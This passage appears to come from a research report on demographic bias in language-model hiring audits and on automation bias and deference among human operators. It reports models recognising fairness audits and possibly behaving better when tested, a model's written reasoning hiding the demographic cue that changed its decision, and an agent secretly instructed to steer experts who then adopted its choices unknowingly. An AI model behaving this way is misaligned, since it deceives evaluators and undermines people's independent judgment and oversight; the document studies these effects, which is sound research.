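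The *callback gap* is the selection-rate gap between white-named and black-named candidates, where the favourable decision is a "yes". Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer add equally to both groups' rates and cancel out, so the gap depends only on the pairs that the model splits, known as discordant pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore

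(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether a split this uneven could be chance. If the race of the name made no difference, the 1,396 discordant pairs should divide like coin tosses, with about 698 on each side. Let *b* and *c* be the two counts. The test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo this is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but four of them share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times, and put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points with 95% confidence.

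A model with a racial gap near zero may still react to names. GPT-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, accepted only the white-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the black-named candidate in 1,421. These counts nearly cancel out, but the two candidates got different answers in 12% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Others may be reactions to particular names for reasons unrelated to race.

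### Results for fourteen models

The table lists the models in the same order as Gao and colleagues, roughly from oldest to newest. Positive gaps favour white or male candidates. A dagger marks gaps that remain significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Race gap (points) | Only white / only black candidate accepted | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
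| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12† | 953 / 443 | +1.92† |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80† |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61† | 381 / 527 | −1.85† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01† | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70† | 404 / 571 | −0.41† |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 / 467 | −0.53† |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68† |
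| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04† | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12† |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | no data |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04† | 543 / 792 | −0.63† |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67† | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60† | 511 / 895 | −0.67† |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured white candidates and the only one that clearly favoured men. Every later model either favoured black candidates or showed no clear racial gap. Seven of the thirteen models favoured black candidates by a margin that remained statistically significant after the correction.

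The human benchmark comes from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names from that experiment, after adjustment for employer and occupation, and say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the experiment's gap in contact rates as 2.1 points, which would make the model's gap about equal to the employers'.

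Comparing gaps in percentage points can also mislead when overall callback rates differ. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, a gap of about 3 points meant 50% more callbacks for white names because callbacks were rare. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its gap meant only about 2% more callbacks for white names. The gap looks worse when measured in rejections, because the model rejected candidates with black names about 25% more often than those with white names.

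### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that older models reproduced a pro-white pattern in their pretraining text, and that post-training later pushed models towards minority candidates and then towards neutrality. Their experiment does not test this explanation, because it compares finished models that differ in size, maker and training text as well as in post-training. Meta's two Llama models came out four months apart, and one had the largest pro-black gap in the study while the other had none.

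Results from a single model are also weak evidence of how 2023 models behaved in general. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) supports the suggestion, having found a tendency to favour white applicants in over two million model-written hiring emails. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, cite a 2023 audit that had already found favouritism towards women and minorities.

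A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Wang and colleagues did this for ten models, using candidate profiles that explicitly stated race, gender and disability. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across all the post-trained models they studied, women were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

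These percentages are hard to interpret because the base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications. Post-training raised the weight on each qualification by 235–352%, so much of the growth in demographic effects may have occurred because the models had started to use the profiles at all. The base models also already leaned slightly towards women and black candidates. Post-training therefore enlarged an existing preference in these models, whereas Gao and colleagues' explanation requires it to have reversed a preference for white candidates.

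Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also compared ten models before and after post-training, but signalled race and gender by name and age by graduation date. Each model chose between two candidates for a vacancy. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a shift seen in eight of the ten. Bone and colleagues tested Olmo at intermediate stages and traced the age bias to supervised fine-tuning, which also brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications.

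Post-training also made the models' decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Human discrimination varies widely from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one employer treats unfairly can try another. Trying another employer helps less if its model produces the same decision.

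Outside hiring decisions, post-training may change less. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise of models' responses to prompts that mentioned an occupation and a demographic group. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged. Comparisons of models before and after post-training are good evidence that it affects how strongly a model reacts to a candidate's identity, but they do not establish that it turned pro-white models into pro-black ones.

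### Why audits of the same models disagree

Gao and colleagues gave each model the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no job description. More context can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models real résumés with simple prompts that warned against discrimination, and found almost no racial or gender gap. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black candidates by 6–9 points when the details were about Meta. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of only 0.37 points.

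Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across all settings, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and always favoured black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Every prompt also contained a warning against bias, so the experiment does not show the effect of the company details alone.

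The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In the open models, they reduced the bias by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates black from white candidates, or men from women, and shifting the activity for every candidate to the midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points.

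A clear job description may reduce bias, the opposite of what a company's publicity does. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no bias between groups on average when models compared résumés with a job description. Some differences within those averages were large, though. One model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's.

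The results also depend on how the question is asked. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, reports that models favoured female names when choosing between two candidates but came close to parity when judging résumés one at a time. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how a forced choice can create a gap. The researchers asked nine models to compare résumés that were identical except for signs of ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they also preferred résumés with an extra section to those without one. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

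Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether such differences in format explain why earlier studies disagree. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to rate, accept or rank candidates for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The callback gap was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Listing a candidate first improved their rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one.

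When shown four copies of one application under different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that recognises an audit might behave better than it would in actual use, so the researchers also hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned being in a fairness test without being asked only about 2% of the time, and the racial gap was still too small to detect. For hiring, but not for lending or medical triage, the data were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

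### Cues other than names

A real résumé conveys identity through its wording as well as the applicant's name. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

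Much of the gap came from the descriptions, which helps explain why it appears to contradict the finding that newer models favour women. In a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The "male" descriptions raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women in the callback test, showed no statistically significant response to the male name, title and pronouns. Its higher estimates for men came from the descriptions. The experiment also measured pay, and a model could invite more women to interview while suggesting lower salaries for them.

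The wording of a job advertisement also affects how models score candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. Acting as recruiters, the models scored how well a job suited a candidate whose profile stated their gender or race. Advertisements with competitive, dominant language lowered women's scores. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style" lowered non-white candidates' scores by a large margin. The results may not apply to much larger models, but firms use models of this size because they are cheap and allow applicants' data to stay in-house.

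Dialect is another cue that a test based on names would miss. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran summarise that work as showing, more broadly, that models responded more favourably when race was stated than when it was conveyed indirectly. One would expect this if post-training had taught models to avoid open prejudice without removing the underlying associations.

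Later evidence is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents a bias against African American Language in reward models, so post-training may teach a preference for mainstream white English. It also notes that the people who supply preference ratings are often unrepresentative. But when Karvonen and Marks signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network instead of names, models favoured candidates from historically black colleges. Indirect cues therefore do not always harm black applicants, perhaps because an alumni network, unlike a dialect, is a credential. Neither study repeats the original experiment on newer models.

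### Stereotypes that models form during use

Some biases can arise without human prejudice in the training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychology experiment in which the player fills jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, four applicants compete for a job, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks one and learns whether the hire succeeded. The goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

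The jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as examples. The researchers measured segregation on a scale from 0, where each group holds all four classes of job equally often, to 2, where each group holds only one. Fair random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because chance differences don't fully even out in 40 rounds. Human players scored 0.84, the leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, even though such models tend to do better on a standard test of stereotypes.

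The players segregated the groups because they explored too little. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, a player who wants more successes has a reason to hire another, and may never learn that a Weki would have done just as well. The high success rate makes segregation more likely, because a player who keeps hiring Tufa doctors loses no successes. The groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so the models were not simply repeating an association with the invented names. Telling the models to value diversity as well as success reduced segregation more reliably than any other remedy the researchers tried.

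An ordinary paired-résumé test cannot detect this kind of bias, because the model evaluates each application without a record of earlier hires. The bias matters for systems that keep records of their own decisions and learn from the results.

### What equal callback rates leave out

Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest education, income and citizenship. If an auditor's black names suggest lower incomes than the white ones, part of the callback gap may be a response to class. Using more names won't solve the problem if the two groups of names still differ in this way. Stating race directly avoids this problem, but few real applicants do so.

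Removing names from résumés does not hide ethnic background, just as it did not hide gender in the admissions essays of the previous section. Chen and Xiao left names out, kept the listed languages identical and varied only a passage about community activities and interests. Models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. However, when they scored the résumés against a job description, any shared effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points out of 100.

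A test that asks for a one-word answer is also simpler than real screening. A real system may rank hundreds of applicants, apply a cut-off and write a summary, and a recruiter then decides how to use its output. The results in this section describe models acting alone. A model that is fair in hiring may also not be fair elsewhere. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 a fairness score of 0.68 out of 1 for recruitment and 0.10 for one mental health task.

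A model can also pass a paired-résumé test while being useless at choosing staff. One that accepted every applicant would have no callback gap, and one that chose at random would have none on average. Castleman and colleagues therefore measured whether nine models could pick the better candidate. They wrote résumés for real job advertisements and added or removed one to three relevant qualifications, so they knew which candidate in each pair was better without relying on past hiring decisions.

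When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 99% of the time. When they differed by one, it chose correctly 87–93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B did so only 44–50% of the time. Most models' mistakes were failures to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate. Accuracy fell by a further 9 percentage points on average when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum.

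The researchers also gave the models equally qualified candidates who differed only in signs of race and gender. When forced to choose, the models picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model when candidates' qualifications were unequal, but it did not select all groups at equal rates. Employers therefore have to test accuracy and equal treatment separately. The accuracy test measures candidates against the job advertisement, and a candidate who meets more of the listed requirements may not do the job better.

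## Automation bias and how to measure it

The résumé tests in the previous section measured what language models recommend without human review. In most organisations an operator sees the recommendation and can override it, so a model's bias affects an applicant only if the operator accepts a biased recommendation. Automation bias may lead operators to do so. Much of the early research on it used simulated cockpits and incorrect recommendations unrelated to race or gender.

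### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid, and looked for two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the procedure. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed one button when the plane passed a marker on the map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the others had only the instruments.

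Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right. Anyone who checked the gauges and map could therefore have avoided every error.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
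| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

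The aid still improved performance overall. The abstract of the 1999 article says that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the unannounced events but not across all 100 events. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Whether that alarm is justified depends on how much worse the new errors are than the ones the aid prevented. In hiring, it also depends on whom the errors affect, since a tool can raise average accuracy while its wrong rejections fall mostly on one group.

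Professionals make commission errors too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the recommendation, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Without that comparison group, the researchers would have blamed automation for errors that some pilots would have made anyway.

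### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

One explanation is that following a recommendation saves effort. *Bias in the Loop* tested this in an experiment with 2,784 participants, who reviewed carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong, and they were more likely than the others to accept wrong figures. The researchers assigned this extra work at random, so the result is good evidence that effort matters.

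Divided attention may make automation bias worse, but it can't be the only cause. The simulator's joystick task needed constant attention, but the students without the aid had the same task and missed almost nothing. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka gave some of them a co-pilot who also watched the instruments, and these pairs made as many errors as students working alone. However, the co-pilots were also solving multiplication problems, so their attention was divided too. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces.

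People may also believe that the machine's judgment is better than their own. In the simulator, students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.59). Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task showed a similar pattern. Yet students underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the true figure was 94%. They answered these questions after the flights, so those who had caught the aid making mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it.

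The two kinds of error may have partly different causes. When Skitka's team explained both to participants in advance, the average number of wrong instructions they followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause. This encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, but neither addresses every mechanism that can produce the behaviour.

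Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the operator knew. In the weak form, the operator follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, the operator knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on the software's recommendation without opening her CV shows the weak form. One who reads the CV, notices ten years of relevant experience and still rejects her because he assumes the software is right shows the strong form. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as misplaced trust. They exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload, so a caseworker with only a few seconds for each file would not count as biased.

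The decision is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an auditor needs a record of what the operator opened or looked at. Asking operators afterwards is unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

### Counting wrong switches

Researchers can measure commission errors directly by having operators decide alone, showing them the AI's recommendation, and counting how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose an operator decides 200 cases and the AI is wrong on 40 of them. The operator's first answer is right in 30 of those 40 cases, but the operator switches to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those 30.

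| The 12 switches as a share of | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 cases | 6% | How often the AI's advice introduces an error |
| The 40 wrong recommendations | 30% | How often a wrong recommendation introduces an error |
| The 30 cases where the operator was right and the AI wrong | 40% | How often the operator gives up a right answer for a wrong one |

Published rates are often not comparable because they use different denominators. A rate based on all cases also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI made half as many mistakes and the operator behaved as before, the 6% would fall to 3% while the 40% stayed the same. The last rate is therefore the best guide to the operator's susceptibility. Operators may accept wrong advice about one group of applicants more readily than about another, so an auditor would have to calculate this rate separately for each group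 to detect unequal treatment.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate based on all cases. In the study, 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, looked at 20 images of tissue samples and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate partly because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI system's estimate beside each one. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level required for one type of DNA sequencing.

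Of the 560 estimates the experts made with AI, 67 crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. In 29 of these the expert corrected a mistake, and in 38 the expert abandoned a right answer. Dividing 38 by 560 gives the published automation bias rate of 7%. Because the denominator includes every case in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, this rate understates how often experts who were initially right switched to the AI's wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6–11%, but the similarity means little unless those studies used the same denominator and equally accurate systems.

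Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 24% and an expert moves from 10% to 27%, the error shrinks from 14 points to 3, but the patient's sample now wrongly qualifies for sequencing.

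The experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. Their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 points without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to establish much.

The study also had no control group that repeated the task without AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might well say 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary variation. A control group would show how many switches to expect from that variation alone.

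### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. The *weight of advice* is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a doctor first estimates a patient's risk at 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and the doctor settles on 55%, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

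Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. The figure was about 45% in one study of algorithmic advice and 54% in a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI. None of these numbers is too high or too low in itself. Moving halfway is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person receiving the advice. Suppose instead that the doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI's have one of 5, and that the errors are unrelated and average out to zero. The weight that minimises the expected squared error is then

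10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

A doctor who gave this AI a weight of 0.54 would trust it too little. If the accuracies were reversed, the best weight would be 0.2, and the same doctor would trust it far too much.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If a doctor's first estimate is 40% and the advice is 60%, moving down to 30% gives a weight of −0.5, and overshooting to 70% gives a weight of 1.5. Many researchers cut such values back to 0 or 1, which hides these unusual reactions.

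Rosbach and colleagues used an alternative that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides how far the person moved from their initial estimate by the sum of that distance and how far their final estimate is from the advice. In the example above, a final estimate of 55% gives 15/(15 + 5), or 0.75. A final estimate of 70% gives 30/(30 + 10), which is also 0.75, so a doctor who stopped short of the advice can get the same score as one who went past it.

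By this measure, the pathologists averaged 0.51. In a separate statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's first estimate 0.55. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because the pathologists and the AI examined the same tissue, and a second look at an image would sometimes have brought a pathologist closer to the AI's figure without any advice.

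### When no answer is correct

Some professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, so researchers cannot measure deference to an AI by counting errors. They can instead randomly choose which option the AI recommends. If the AI has no influence, the share of people who choose each option will not depend on which one it recommends.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what effect a policy had. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts'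 judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions.

The analysis involved four choices between reasonable options, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for that option.

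On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still match it about half the time, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore also report the effect of the flip, which was 72 percentage points. This is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) and when the agent favoured the alternative (14%). If the agent never pushed anyone towards the option it didn't favour, it determined 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those happened to match the agent's option.

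Many analysts probably had no firm view for the agent to overturn. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent stated its preference on 77% of the choices before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

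The analysts' accounts rarely revealed this influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Written reasons could easily mislead an employer that uses them to check whether operators think for themselves.

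The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. The coin flip shifted it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one final recommendation, so the trial had much less data on it than on the four earlier choices. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Its randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect.

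The trial used a single task with invented data, and the agent was instructed to argue for one side, which it did more consistently than an ordinary agent might. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic makes the agent, and its staff helped to run the trial. It had little commercial reason to exaggerate how easily the agent sways experts, but it does benefit from the results on quality and speed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

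This trial measures deference, which is broader than automation bias. Following the agent was not an error, because both options were defensible and the analysts did not ignore evidence against them. An analyst who sees two equally good methods loses little by accepting a suggestion. The risk is greater when many analysts use the same agent, because their agreement can look like independent confirmation. KIberblick reports that the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preferences.

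### Operators who give AI too little weight

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI system's probabilities for each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

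The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. Given what the radiologist has already seen, the AI's result is four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if not. The odds should rise to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. A radiologist who gives the result too little weight might only double the odds, to 2 to 4, and report 33%. The researchers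 call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made diagnoses worse, because even underweighted information should help. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raises the AI's predicted probability of it, the radiologist who treats the two as independent counts some of the same evidence twice. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still become too confident when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

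Fact-checkers also gave AI too little influence, apparently for a different reason. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had online participants classify statements as true or false and rewarded them for their performance. Participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, but when the AI was confident, participants were significantly less accurate than if they had simply followed it.

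The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but were too sure of their own judgment, so they followed the AI too little. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory of automation bias predicts, although this did little to reduce the quality of their own assessments.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, received a test result and estimated it again. To isolate the effect of the AI label, the researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, which physicians use routinely, and kept its accuracy the same. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick test, and about a third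 largely ignored the AI.

Some of that caution may be reasonable, since physicians know the dipstick from practice and had only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. Those who used the AI also mistakenly treated its positive and negative results as equally informative. The AI label led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

The best-known explanation for such reluctance is algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues describe 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed human judgment. This distrust could explain the Danish result, but it does not fit the fact-checkers, whose main problem was overconfidence. Two operators may therefore override good advice equally often for different reasons.

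### How both findings can be true

An operator can follow too much bad advice and too little good advice. Suppose an operator working alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and the AI gets 90 right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right at first | 64 | 6 |
| Operator wrong at first | 26 | 4 |

They disagree in 32 cases, and the operator switches to the AI's answer in half of them, giving up 3 right answers and correcting 13 wrong ones. This leaves 80 correct decisions. A researcher who counts wrong switches will report automation bias, because the operator abandoned 3 of 6 right answers, while one who counts rejected good advice will report algorithm aversion, because the operator rejected it in 13 of 26 cases. Telling this operator to trust the AI more would reduce the rejections of good advice but increase the wrong switches. The operator's real weakness is being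 unable to tell good advice from bad, since the switching rate was 50% for both. Researchers can measure this by reporting the two switching rates side by side.

The task also affects the result. Radiologists and fact-checkers can check a prediction against their own evidence, whereas the students in the simulator could stop looking at the gauges and wait for an announcement. Unlike the systems in the radiology and fact-checking experiments, Claude Code gave arguments as well as a preference, and usually gave them first. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them varied only the task.

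Job experience often reduces deference, but not reliably. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of experience. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who completed a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up progress to check the agent's work. In a 2023 mammogram study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, however, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the least experienced followed it most. In the Anthropic trial, experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones,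 perhaps because years with reliable equipment had taught them to assume nothing was wrong when there was no warning.

*Bias in the Loop* cites Horowitz and Kahn (2024) among the evidence that knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task influence whether people lean towards automation bias or algorithm aversion. Two doctors with the same medical training but different knowledge of AI might therefore err in opposite directions.

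Incentives seem to matter less than one might expect. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect in *Bias in the Loop*, and the fact-checkers underused the AI even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, the pilots did no better. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

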